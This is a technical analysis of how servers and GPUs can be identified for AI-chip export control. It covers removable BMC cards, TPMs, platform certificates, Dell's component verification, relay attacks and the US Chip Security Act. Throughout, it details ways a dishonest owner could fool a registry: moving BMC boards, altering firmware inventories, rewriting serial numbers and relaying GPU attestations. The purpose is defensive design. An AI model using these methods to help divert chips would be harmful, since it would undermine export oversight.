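In many newer servers, including some of NVIDIA's and Lenovo's AI systems, the BMC is on a removable card that a technician can replace in an ordinary repair. Any key on the card leaves with it, while the GPUs and their keys stay in the server. A registry that identifies servers by the BMC's key would therefore record an honest repair as a change of identity and miss some dishonest swaps. Server makers partly address this with a signed list of the parts in each server. But Dell's list, the best documented, identifies nearly every part by recorded data such as a serial number, and Dell does not name GPUs among the parts it covers.

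### A BMC on its own card

The Open Compute Project's standard for such cards is the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM). Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) describes it as an electrical and mechanical standard that moves management, security and control functions onto a separate module. The processors and memory stay on the main board, known in the standard as the host processor module.

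The split saves design work because a manufacturer can redesign the host board for a new processor and keep the same card. One motherboard design can also take several different management cards, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023).

*Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete card design from Lenovo and Cloudflare. The card has an AST2600 running OpenBMC and a separate ASPEED security chip, the AST1060, that checks firmware before the other chips run it. It also has a removable TPM under a tamper-proof screw and stores the host's start-up firmware. Flex (2025), a contract manufacturer, sells two similar cards with the same two ASPEED chips and an Infineon TPM.

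In the Argus design, the AST1060's documented function is to hold the keys used to check firmware signatures. Those keys can be the same on every card, so the chip does not necessarily give the card an identity. A registry would have to ask the manufacturer whether the chip also has its own signing key and who certified it.

### What the card checks before it starts the server

When an Argus server gets power, the card starts first and decides whether to turn on the rest:

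1. The AST1060 checks its own firmware, then the BMC's, then the host's start-up firmware.
2. The BMC starts and reads a small inventory chip on the host board to learn what kind of board it is.
3. The BMC can also check the host board cryptographically, but this step is optional.
4. If the BMC recognises the board, the card turns on the board's power. If not, the BMC loads a minimal configuration and the start-up stops.

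Without the optional step, this is a compatibility check. The inventory chip stores written data such as a product name, so a card from one server would start a second server of the same model. The TPM and the host's firmware are on the card, so much of what the TPM reports about the host's start-up would probably stay the same in the second server.

With the optional step, a manufacturer could give each host board a key and make the card reject every host board but its own. That would tie the card to a host board but not to any GPUs, which are on a third board in an HGX server.

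An internal lock prevents anyone from pulling out the Argus card without opening the chassis, and an optional switch detects an open cover even while the server is unplugged. These measures help guard against visitors to a data centre, but the server's owner can open the chassis at any time. The BMC stores the record of the opening, so an owner who controls the BMC's firmware could probably hide it.

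Flex also supplies an adapter board that lets the BMC run without a server, so developers can test software on it. An owner could presumably use such an adapter to keep a registered card powered and answering challenges outside its server.

### An ordinary spare part

NVIDIA's *DC-SCM Module Replacement* describes how to replace the DC-SCM card in the DGX B300, an eight-GPU server. A technician confirms that the card has failed and gets a new one from NVIDIA. The technician then pulls out the motherboard tray, removes a bay holding a BlueField-3 network card, releases a latch and slides out the DC-SCM. After installing the new card, the technician updates the firmware, runs a health check and sends the failed card to NVIDIA. The procedure includes no step for transferring an identity or recording a new one.

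The TPM is also replaceable. On the DGX B200 it sits on the motherboard tray beneath a carrier for network connectors, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement*. If the server encrypts its data drives, the administrator has to turn encryption off before the swap and set it up again afterwards, presumably because the new TPM lacks the old one's secrets. The new TPM would also have a different identity key, which a registry would need to enrol. Unlike the DC-SCM procedure, the TPM procedure has no step for returning the old part.

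Lenovo calls its version of the card a system I/O board. In one of its eight-GPU servers, four screws hold the board in place, and Lenovo's *Install the system I/O board* restricts installation to technicians the company has certified. Afterwards they update the firmware, restore the saved configuration, reinstall a licence key for paid features and, optionally, turn on Secure Boot.

Removing the card from Lenovo's GB200 server takes much more work. Lenovo's *Remove the system I/O board (DCSCM)* requires the technician to back up the settings, take the tray out of its enclosure and remove the adapter cards, drive cages, water-cooling loop and host board. The technician can then undo the two small screws that hold the card. This would inconvenience a smuggler, but the tools are mostly screwdrivers and cooling supplies that any authorised repair shop would have.

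Dell, by contrast, has made the TPM harder to remove. Up to the 16th generation of Dell's servers, the TPM was an optional plug-in module. Dell (2026) says it solders one to the board of every server from the 17th generation on. A thief then has to desolder the TPM or take the whole board, but a technician who replaces a faulty board also replaces a working TPM.

### Which keys move with the card

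| Key | Where it is | If the card moves to another server |
|---|---|---|
| BMC's web server key and anything else in its flash | DC-SCM | Moves |
| Any signing key in the card's root of trust | DC-SCM | Moves |
| TPM's keys | DC-SCM in the Argus and Flex designs, motherboard tray in the DGX B200 | Moves only if the TPM is on the card |
| Keys of the eRoTs for the HMC, FPGA and NVSwitches | GPU tray in the DGX B200 | Stays |
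| GPU's fused identity key | GPU die | Stays |

NVIDIA does not specify where the DGX B300 stores the host BMC's eRoT key. The key is probably on the DC-SCM, because the eRoT has to control the BMC's flash chip. If so, NVIDIA's best-protected BMC identity is on one of the easiest boards to remove.

### Re-entering the serial number

Repairing a Lenovo server, like repairing the HPE servers in section 4, can involve restoring its written identity. For the SR635, a general-purpose server, Lenovo's *Update the Vital Product Data (VPD)* requires technicians to re-enter the machine type, serial number and model after replacing the system board. Restoring the UUID is optional, so a registry that identifies servers by UUID could lose track of one after a legitimate repair.

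Lenovo provides two tools for setting a server's machine type and serial number. The one built into the server sets them only if both are blank, which stops someone from casually changing them on a working machine. Lenovo lists no such limit for its command-line tool, which can run on the host without a BMC login or over the network with one.

Serial numbers need to be rewritable because warranty and support records depend on them. When a failed board is replaced, writing the server's original serial number to the new board lets the support desk match the server to its existing records.

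### Telling a repair from a transplant

Suppose a registry records a server's serial number and the keys of its BMC, TPM and eight GPUs. The table shows how the server would compare with that record after each of four events, if the BMC and TPM are both on the card.

| What happened | Serial number | BMC and TPM keys | GPU keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a failed card | Same, once re-entered | New | Same |
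| A technician replaces one failed GPU | Same | Same | One of eight is new |
| The owner sells the GPUs and keeps the rest | Same | Same | Missing or new |
| The owner moves the card to a second server | Whatever the owner enters | Same | All eight are new |

A registry that checked only the BMC and TPM keys would flag the failed card, which is the honest case, but would not detect either dishonest case. Adding the serial number hardly helps, because the owner can control it. The GPU keys distinguish the cases much better. If all eight GPUs still respond and only the card's keys have changed, a repair is the likely explanation.

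Ideally the old card would sign a statement naming its replacement, but a card that needs replacing usually can't sign anything. As with HPE's repairs, the registry would need the manufacturer's confirmation instead. NVIDIA ships the replacement DC-SCM for a DGX B300 and gets the failed one back, so it could confirm both the shipment and the return to a registry. Lenovo's GB200 instructions mention only that the technician may have to return the old part.

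Returned parts cause a smaller problem. If a manufacturer refurbishes a card and sends it to another customer, its registered key appears in an unfamiliar server, as it would after a transplant. The manufacturer would need to replace the key or report the new owner to the registry.

Gradual replacement is harder to deal with. The owner of an eight-GPU server could report one failed GPU a month, and after eight months none of the original GPUs would be left, though each report looked ordinary. A registry could limit this by accepting a new GPU only when the manufacturer confirms that it has received the old one. GPUs do fail, so a limit on repairs would punish some honest owners, but having to return the failed part would be a small burden for them.

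### Platform certificates

The standard signed parts list is the platform certificate. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, defines its format and published the latest version in January 2026. According to that version, the certificate states that a platform contains one or more unique roots of trust, such as a TPM, and a specific set of components.

In simplified form, the issuer computes

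*s* = Sign(*k*, *t* ‖ *c*₁ ‖ *c*₂ ‖ … ‖ *c*ₙ)

where *k* is the issuer's private key, *t* identifies the root of trust and each *c* is an entry for one component. A verifier checks the signature, challenges the root of trust to prove that it is the one in *t*, and compares the entries with what is in the server today.

The signature and the challenge are cryptographic, but the comparison is only as reliable as the current inventory. An entry can include a manufacturer, model, serial number and network address, all of which are written data. Issuers can add other details, and Trusted Computing Group's *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024) lists extensibility among the changes in version 2.0. A fingerprint of a GPU's identity certificate would be a natural addition.

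Intel's scheme depends heavily on the root of trust in *t*. Intel signs a certificate for each platform and binds it to the TPM installed at the factory. The check compares the TPM with the certificate and with the serial numbers of the system and motherboard. If the TPM were replaced, as described in the DGX B200 manual, such a certificate would no longer match, even if every other part were original.

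The standard handles legitimate changes with delta certificates, which list what has changed since the original certificate. A system integrator who adds a network card can issue one. Anyone can issue a platform certificate, whether original or delta, and the verifier decides which issuers to trust. For a registry, this choice matters as much as the cryptography. If it accepted deltas from any reseller, a dishonest one could certify the removal of eight GPUs as an authorised change.

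### Dell's Secured Component Verification

Dell's version is Secured Component Verification (SCV). At the factory, software on the finished server collects identifying details of its parts. Dell puts these into a certificate together with a public key whose matching private key is in iDRAC, Dell's BMC. A hardware security module, a device that guards signing keys, signs the certificate, and Dell stores copies in iDRAC and in a central location, according to Dell (2020).

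When the server arrives, the customer starts it from a trusted operating system and downloads Dell's checking tool. The tool then does four things:

1. It gets the certificate from iDRAC and checks Dell's signature.
2. It challenges iDRAC to prove that it has the private key matching the certificate.
3. It collects an inventory of the parts now in the server.
4. It compares this inventory with the certificate and reports any mismatch.

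SCV identifies iDRAC by a key and most other parts by their descriptions. NCC Group's *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review that Dell commissioned, found that only iDRAC and the TPM could attest remotely, and that the list included an identity certificate only for iDRAC. The inventory did not use challenge and response. Most component makers did not yet offer strong attestation.

That has changed for GPUs, because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips have their own certified keys. Dell's iDRAC also now uses such keys, through SPDM, to check the identity, firmware and configuration of storage controllers and supported input/output cards, but Dell does not name GPUs among the parts it checks.

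Dell's SCV guide (2022) doesn't name GPUs either. The parts it covers include processors, memory, drives, network cards and "PCIe add-on cards". A GPU on an ordinary plug-in card would probably count as one of these cards, but it is less clear whether the GPUs on an HGX board would. Version 1.5 of the tool also excluded a few models, among them the C4140, a four-GPU server.

By default the tool doesn't check which slot a part is in, but the customer can turn this check on. Version 1.5 did not support part replacement or servers sold through resellers that modify them. By January 2026 Dell had added a delta certificate for authorised changes by its partners and system integrators.

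### When the customer is the suspect

NCC Group assessed SCV against one kind of attacker, someone who intercepts a server on its way to the customer and tampers with it. Having the customer run the check makes sense against that attacker, and NCC Group advises wiping the boot drive and resetting iDRAC before running it.

In chip tracking, a dishonest owner can run the tool before removing any GPUs and keep the report, or alter the software that collects the inventory. Dell's certificate would still be genuine, but it describes the server as it was when it left the factory.

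SCV is meant for use at delivery, but customers can run it again later. The tool can also connect to iDRAC over the network, so a registry with an iDRAC login could run the check itself every month. The registry would then no longer need to trust the owner's operating system, but it would still need to trust iDRAC, which would supply the description of the other parts.

The check is partly circular even when the customer is honest. The tool that checks iDRAC runs on the host, and Moore notes that before any operating system starts, the host runs the contents of virtual disks that iDRAC supplies. A compromised iDRAC could use these disks to interfere with the operating system that the customer trusts, and the challenge in step 2 would probably not reveal it.

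### Dell's record with keys

NCC Group's findings on the iDRAC key itself are mostly reassuring. Each iDRAC9 has its own private key in a hardware-protected store, and a root key unique to the chip encrypts its contents. Someone who desoldered the storage chip would get only encrypted data.

Dell's start-up check also looks stronger than the ones that failed on HPE's iLO 5 and Supermicro's X13SEM-F. On iDRAC9, it covers both bootloaders, the kernel and the file system, and the chip rejects older firmware even if Dell signed it. iDRAC10 adds a separate security processor for keys and other secrets, which gives them some protection if an attacker takes over the rest of the BMC.

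NCC Group worked from documents, source code and network access to one running server. A registry would want tests of both key extraction and factory compromise, but NCC Group excluded compromises of Dell's factory from its scope and did not report trying to extract a key from a chip in a laboratory.

Moore's 2026 study is less favorable to Dell, which accounts for twelve of its 123 confirmed findings; no vendor has more. The finding most relevant to identity is the shared set-up key mentioned in section 6, which Dell used from iDRAC7 to iDRAC10. This key is separate from the per-unit key that SCV uses, so a BMC can hold both a well-protected unique key and a shared one, and a registry has to check which one is used to sign.

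Moore also found that iDRAC10's firmware contains a fallback key for encrypting configuration data, with a developer's note to remove it before release. A Dell BMC also gives out an identifier before login, and anyone who can reach the BMC can use that identifier to work out the server's service tag, the serial number that Dell's support system relies on.

Because of an older flaw, CVE-2020-5366, the iDRAC9 BMC did not restrict file requests to the intended folder, so a user could read other files, possibly including any key stored as a file.

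### HPE, Supermicro and a PC maker

HPE also uses platform certificates. Its server security guide lists a Platform Certificate Verification Tool, and iLO 5 gained support for these certificates alongside the TPM-based identity described in section 4. Prowess Consulting compared this tool with Dell's in a paper that Dell published, and preferred Dell's, partly because it was faster. Speed matters to a company checking 500 new servers, but it doesn't affect whether an owner can fool either tool.

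HPE also designed a check for repeated use. From version 1.10, iLO 6 uses SPDM to authenticate option cards, according to HPE's *iLO and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM)*. Management software can request measurements from those cards and from the TPM at regular intervals. HPE's example is a storage controller. A registry interested in GPUs would need HPE to confirm that a particular GPU model supports the check and that iLO passes on the GPU's signature, rather than only reporting that the signature was valid.

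In its *Security Features Descriptions*, Supermicro promises signed certificates and a secure device identity so that customers can confirm that a server matches what it built. The document does not specify which parts have keys or whether the scheme covers GPUs. Those would be the most useful details for Supermicro to publish, since it made the servers in the replica case.

A platform certificate can list graphics hardware. HP, the PC maker that separated from HPE in 2015, has a command that compares a PC with its platform certificate. The comparison covers the graphics card, processor, memory and a fingerprint of the certificate for the PC's security chip.

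| | Who signs the list | Where the list is kept | Are GPUs on it? | How parts are identified | When the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell SCV | Dell | iDRAC and a central store at Dell | Not named, but plug-in cards are | iDRAC by key, most others by written data | On delivery, and again if someone reruns it |
| HPE | HPE, presumably | Probably iLO | Not confirmed | Option cards by key on iLO 6, if they support SPDM | On delivery for the list, repeatedly for SPDM |
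| Supermicro | Supermicro, presumably | Not specified | Not specified | Certificates, for unspecified parts | On delivery |
| HP PCs | HP, presumably | On the PC or in a shared folder | Graphics card included | Security chip by certificate, others not specified | On request |

### One swapped GPU, checked two ways

Suppose the owner of a registered server with eight GPUs removes GPU 3, sells it abroad and fits a broken one in its place. The owner has also altered the host BMC's firmware so that the inventory still shows GPU 3's old serial number.

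The registry can use a list of serial numbers to check the server's inventory, comparing eight entries. All eight match, so the server passes. The list would have caught a careless owner who left the inventory alone, but an owner who controls the firmware can easily rewrite one line of the inventory.

Now suppose the list contains a fingerprint of each GPU's identity certificate instead, *h*₁ to *h*₈. The registry sends a different nonce to each GPU, *n*₁ to *n*₈, and expects eight signed reports. For each one it checks the signature, the nonce and the certificate chain, and then compares the identity certificate with the list. Seven GPUs pass. The owner has several options for the missing one:

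| What the owner sends for GPU 3 | Result |
|---|---|
| The old serial number and no signature | Fails, because there is nothing to check |
| A report from a different working GPU | Fails, because its certificate does not match *h*₃ |
| GPU 3's old certificate, saved before the sale | Fails, because the owner cannot sign *n*₃ |
| A second report from GPU 5 | Fails, because GPU 5's certificate matches *h*₅ |
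| A report from GPU 3 itself, forwarded from its new location | Passes, unless the registry notices the delay |

Only forwarding works, and it requires the buyer to keep GPU 3 connected and respond to every request from the registry. That would be hard for a smuggling operation, but possible.

An honest owner who replaced a failed GPU 3 would also fail this check, because the new GPU has a valid NVIDIA certificate but isn't on the list. The registry would then need a delta certificate that removes *h*₃ and adds the new fingerprint, ideally issued by NVIDIA or the server maker after it had received the faulty GPU.

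A registry could make its own parts lists without waiting for server makers to add GPU keys to theirs. The standard lets anyone issue a platform certificate, so the registry could inspect a server at registration, collect the certificates of its eight GPUs, the BMC's security chip and the TPM, and sign the list. It would have to send an inspector or trust the factory to confirm that the parts were in one chassis that day. After that, it could repeat the check as often as it liked and decide whose repairs to accept.

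## Can a BMC-held key be copied, moved or used without the GPUs?

A BMC-held key can be copied, moved or used without the GPUs, but copying is often the hardest of the three and the least necessary. Anyone who controls a BMC's software can copy a key from its flash memory. A key in a separate security chip is much harder to copy, but the chip stays on its board when the GPUs are removed, and the owner can still use it to produce signatures. If a registry identifies servers only by such keys, an owner can remove thousands of GPUs and still pass every check.

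### Which keys have researchers extracted?

The attacks on HPE, Supermicro, AMI and OpenBMC firmware show that an intruder or a dishonest owner can make a BMC run altered software and report false information. None of that research describes extracting a private key from a separate security chip. The researchers recovered only secrets that the BMC's main processor could read, including those behind iLO 5's firmware encryption, which were inside the BMC chip. A registry should therefore ask whether the BMC's software can read a key, because storing the key in a chip doesn't by itself prevent that.

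This is weak evidence that separate chips are secure, because few of the researchers tested them.

Attackers can extract keys from protected hardware too. TEE.fail, an attack reported in October 2025, targets trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, researchers recovered an Intel attestation key by observing the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that the attack works on every Intel processor that currently supports these environments. An attacker with the key can make even another company's processor pass as a protected Intel one.

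An eRoT or a GPU should not expose its identity key in this way, because the key never leaves the chip. But TEE.fail shows how cheaply hardware can be attacked. It needed about $1,000, whereas the plan cited in Section 1 was for defending AI chips against a secret project with a budget of around $1 billion.

### Selling the GPUs without touching the key

A registry that treats a BMC's signature as evidence of GPUs assumes that the registered key made the signature, that the key is still in the registered server, and that the GPUs are in that server too. Extracting the key undermines only the assumption about who signed. An owner who wants to sell the GPUs can leave the key in place and remove the GPUs with ordinary tools.

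That owner doesn't need a vulnerability, a guessed password or altered firmware. Even a BMC with no flaws would answer correctly before and after the sale, because its signature doesn't cover the GPUs. The history of BMC compromise matters mainly when the key is in the BMC's own storage, or when the registry also relies on something the BMC reports, such as a list of installed parts.

### Borrowing a report from another GPU

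A signature made by a GPU rather than a BMC can still come from a GPU other than the one the customer is using. TEE.fail demonstrated this with NVIDIA's Confidential Compute, which protects a customer's data from the operator of a rented server. The GPU signs a report that should assure the customer that this protection is on, but the report isn't tied to the customer's virtual machine. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can take a valid report from a GPU they run themselves and present it as coming from the customer's GPU. The customer's work could then run without protection while the check passed.

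A registry is harder to fool than that customer, who only wants to know that some genuine GPU is protecting the data. A registry with a list of certificates, as in section 8's example, would accept only the registered GPU, though that GPU could be somewhere else.

A server could try to link its TPM to its GPUs by having the TPM sign a fingerprint of all eight GPU reports. This helps if someone trustworthy runs the software that collects the reports. In chip tracking, the suspect runs that software and could have the TPM sign a fingerprint of reports sent from abroad.

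### Five kinds of identity compared

The table shows how the four ways of separating an identity from its GPUs apply to the main places an identity can be held. An asterisk marks a cell based only on design reasoning.

| Identity | Copying | Moving | Relaying | Misuse in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written serial number | Easy: 33,440 machines gave strangers their identifier | Easy: defendants allegedly moved labels to replicas | Unnecessary, because a copy works as well* | Easy: Lenovo's command-line tool can rewrite it |
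| Key shared across units | Easy: 13,669 hosts used a private key from public firmware | Unnecessary* | Unnecessary* | Easy: anyone with the key can sign anything* |
| Per-unit key in BMC flash | Easy with control of the BMC: researchers read iLO 5's password key | Easy: technicians replace the whole BMC board | Possible* | Easy: altered firmware ran on Supermicro boards |
| Key in a security chip on the BMC board | Hard* | Easy: technicians replace the whole BMC board | Possible: the BMC forwards requests to such chips by design | Possible if the chip signs what the BMC gives it* |
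| Key in the GPU | Hard* | Only by moving the GPU* | Possible: TEE.fail used another GPU's report | Limited, because the GPU reports only on itself* |

Some of the documented cases are close parallels rather than direct proof. The iLO 5 researchers recovered a key that protected passwords, but an identity key in the same kind of file would have been equally readable. NVIDIA's repair manual for the DGX B300 shows that the BMC's board comes out as a unit. No step in the procedure would prevent someone from using that board to deceive a registry, but the manual doesn't show anyone doing so.

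Both "hard" ratings assume that the chips work as they are supposed to, and rely on no one having published an extraction in the cases above. The laboratory tools mentioned in section 1 might work on the GPU's key. A patient owner with a laboratory could change either rating to "possible" for one server, but would have to repeat most of the work for the next.

Misuse in place depends on whether the chip signs whatever the BMC sends or, like NVIDIA's eRoTs, only what it has measured itself.

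The GPU's key differs most clearly from the others when the GPUs are removed from the rack, because every other identity in the table can stay behind.

### What the BMC reports and what it forwards

A list of eight GPUs can reach a registry through the BMC in several forms that look similar on a screen. The weakest is the BMC's ordinary inventory, which is unsigned. Signing it with the BMC's key would show which BMC sent the list and that nobody changed it on the way, but the BMC's firmware would still control what the list contains.

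The BMC can check the GPUs and report the result. The Open Compute Project's attestation design lets the main processor, a trusted BMC or a separate service act as the verifier. The verifier identifies the devices present, checks their signatures and compares the results with a reference list, which can name the individual devices allowed in the server. This may be convenient for a cloud company with many servers, but for a registry, the message "all eight GPUs passed" is only as reliable as the BMC's firmware. Altered firmware could send that message from an empty chassis.

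The registry can avoid this problem by asking for the GPUs' signed reports and checking them itself, since neither the BMC nor the host's driver can alter a report without invalidating its signature.

With forwarding, the registry still cannot determine where a signature was made. According to NVIDIA, the step in which the GB200 switch tray's BMC gathers measurements is invisible to the outside verifier. The verifier connects to the BMC's network port and receives a valid report, but it cannot check whether the BMC reaches the signer over a short bus inside the tray or a cable to another building.

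### A registry of 1,000 servers

Suppose a registry enrols 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each. It records one key per server, held in a security chip on the BMC's board, and sends each BMC a new nonce every day. The owner then removes all the GPUs from 350 of the servers, sells those GPUs abroad and leaves everything else switched on.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs at the registered site | 8,000 | 5,200 |
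| Valid answers from BMC keys | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| GPUs listed by honest BMC firmware | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| GPUs listed by altered BMC firmware | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Valid GPU signatures, no relaying | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| Valid GPU signatures, with relaying | 8,000 | 8,000 |

If the registry checks only the BMC keys, it receives 1,000 correct answers every day even though 35% of the GPUs are gone. Asking for inventories would reveal the loss if the firmware were unaltered, but the owner could alter the firmware of the 350 empty servers to keep the reported total at 8,000 GPUs.

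If the security chip also measures the BMC's firmware, as NVIDIA's eRoTs do, the alteration might show up in the chip's report. The owner would then need a way to change the inventory without changing the measured firmware. Section 5 described such a way on Supermicro boards, where an altered settings file can add a program that runs at every start.

Now suppose the registry has also recorded the certificates of all 8,000 GPUs and requires a freshly signed report from each one. After the sale, it receives 5,200 valid reports. Its records show which GPUs are missing and which servers they were in, and changing the BMC's inventory cannot produce valid reports for them.

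Some GPUs will fail to respond for innocent reasons. If 1% are out of service on a typical day, and the faults are independent, about 80 GPUs in 77 different servers won't respond. The sale, by contrast, removes every GPU from 350 servers. An owner who took only 80 GPUs, each from a different server, would be much harder to catch this way. The registry would have to confirm individual failures with the manufacturer, as section 8 suggested.

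### What relaying still allows

The owner can restore the missing 2,800 answers by forwarding each nonce to the GPU's new location. The registry again receives 8,000 valid signatures, while the buyer abroad uses the GPUs for any purpose they choose.

This scheme needs the buyer's continuing help, as described for a single GPU in section 8. With 2,800 GPUs, a power cut at the buyer's site would stop all of them responding at once. The owner also has to run a secret network service for years, rather than just remove some GPUs and do nothing more.

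Timing can make the scheme riskier still. Suppose the servers are registered in Singapore and the GPUs are in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light, the detour adds

2 × 2,600 km ÷ 300 km per millisecond ≈ 17 milliseconds

A verifier close to the registered site could detect the extra delay if GPU signing time varies by much less than that delay. Reports collected through a BMC are poorly suited to this. On NVIDIA's switch tray, the BMC handles each request as a background task and the verifier polls until it finishes, so the delay depends on the BMC as well as the distance.

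Timing also gives only an imprecise location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centres in the same city.

A location check cannot show who is using a GPU. An owner who wants to serve a banned customer can leave all 8,000 GPUs in place and rent them out over the internet.

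### Testing the replicas

In the 2026 prosecution over diverted Supermicro servers (section 1), the defendants allegedly moved serial-number labels, the weakest identity in the table, onto non-working replicas. Doing so would not have required attacking a BMC or a key.

A non-working replica can't answer a challenge, so an inspector who tried to test one would have caught the scheme with either a BMC key or a GPU key. The BMC test would be quicker because a BMC starts before the rest of the server. But a more careful smuggler could keep the original BMC boards for the inspection and fit replacements, which are ordinary spare parts, in the servers being shipped out.

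The GPUs' keys can't stay behind in the same way. To pass a GPU test, the replicas would need a relay to the real GPUs. An inspector could block most relays by unplugging the network cable and sending the challenge from a laptop, although a hidden radio link might still work.

The inspector could test a random sample of the servers instead of all of them. If 35% of the servers at a site have lost their GPUs, the chance that ten chosen at random all still have theirs is about 0.65¹⁰, or 1.3%. This works only if the inspector chooses the servers and the owner has no time to rearrange them.

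### The Chip Security Act

That condition matters for the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips, so that someone can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

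The bill would require only one mechanism, which the Commerce Department would choose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures.

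A key in the BMC would probably fit this definition. But a mechanism that identified only the BMC's board might also fit, unless the department read "reliable verification" strictly. The bill calls for reliability "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day it becomes law. The level of protection will therefore depend heavily on the rules the department writes.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill describes on-site audits as "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so owners could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The replica case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly swapped the labels before a visit they knew was coming.

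In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. According to Newsroom America, Foster added that they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it. Although Foster supports the bill, NVIDIA's own tracking software makes his account easy to believe.

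The act was still not law in early December 2026. Congressional leaders were preparing to attach chip measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), his was the last approval needed to add three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them, because it was among three chip-security bills being considered for the defence bill in November.

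### NVIDIA's location software

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs will have to use Fleet Intelligence, its existing tracking service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA did not give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

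The service does not use the BMC as its source of identity. It relies on an agent, a small program that the operator installs on each server's operating system. The check has several steps, which NVIDIA describes in its introduction to the service:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs them with a key that has an NVIDIA certificate.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.
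4. That service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on request. They use the strongest identity in the table above, and an operator who alters the agent still can't forge a GPU's signature. But NVIDIA's introduction doesn't specify who chooses the nonce. If the agent chose it, an operator could collect reports in advance and submit them after the GPUs had left, as in the example in section 2. The Commerce Department should ask who chooses the nonce before relying on the results.

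The evidence about location is less clear. In NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, machines belong to "compute zones", which can represent data centres, states or countries. A new machine has no zone until the operator assigns one by hand, so the zone is written data, like a serial number. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites. Delays are harder to fake, but they locate only the device that responds. If the agent responds without involving the GPU, that device is the host computer.

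The same guide says the operator can download the inventory as a CSV file. Anyone can edit that file, so an auditor should get the record directly from NVIDIA. The guide also says the service keeps data for 365 days by default, and that the customer can change this period. An authority that wanted to recognise a machine several years later would need its own copy.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, NVIDIA's chief executive says the company's Fleet Intelligence service can help detect and prevent smuggling, but adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

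### The case for the BMC

Fleet Intelligence's limits are a good argument for giving the BMC some role. Its agent runs on the host's operating system, so it stops when the host is off, and the customer can remove it. The BMC doesn't depend on the host, and nearly every server maker includes one, even in servers whose AI chips come from NVIDIA's competitors.

A BMC could also help the registry work out why all eight GPUs in a server fail to respond. The site may have lost power or its network connection, but a valid response from the BMC rules out both, at least if nobody is relaying it. The registry could then ask why the server has power but no GPUs. The BMC's key can serve this purpose even though it provides no evidence about the GPUs.

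The GPUs probably have no power while the server is off, so the BMC can't make them sign then. It could switch the server on, or collect GPU reports while the server is on but its operating system isn't running. A management controller with a direct connection to the GPUs, such as NVIDIA's HMC, would be the natural part to do this. If NVIDIA documented a way to do it, this would combine the BMC's independence from the customer with the GPU's better key.

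The argument is strongest for older machines. Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An H100 can sign reports, as section 2 described, so a registry could collect them without Fleet Intelligence. The A100 came before Hopper, and NVIDIA presents the on-die root of trust as new in Hopper. For A100 servers, a key in the TPM or the BMC may therefore be the best available.

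Manufacturers can add features to a BMC through a firmware update, even in a server they sold years ago. If the board already has a security chip with its own key, an update could let a registry send challenges to that chip. Otherwise, the update could only create a key in the BMC's existing storage, where anyone who controls the BMC can copy it. On an A100 server, such a key would be better than a serial number, but mainly because forging it takes more skill. The owner also decides whether to install the update.

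### Registering a whole server

Most of the chip-tracking proposals discussed so far, including those by Avellar and Grunewald and by Tee and Happel, identify chips rather than servers. The Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence also focus on chips. The Open Compute Project has a design for checking all the parts of a server. It wrote the design for cloud companies that want to check their own equipment, but a registry could adapt it to check the kind of parts list proposed in section 8.

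A separate Open Compute Project specification on device identity would make this easier. It lets a device hold certificates from several issuers and present whichever one a verifier requests. A registry could therefore issue its own certificate for a GPU or a security chip without replacing the manufacturer's or the owner's. If someone later stole the manufacturer's issuing key, the registry could still recognise the devices it had already enrolled.

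The specification also deals with a thief who copies a chip's secret before delivery. In Caliptra, the root of trust in ASPEED's newest BMC chip, one of the identity keys depends on two secrets:

key = KDF(*u*, *e*)

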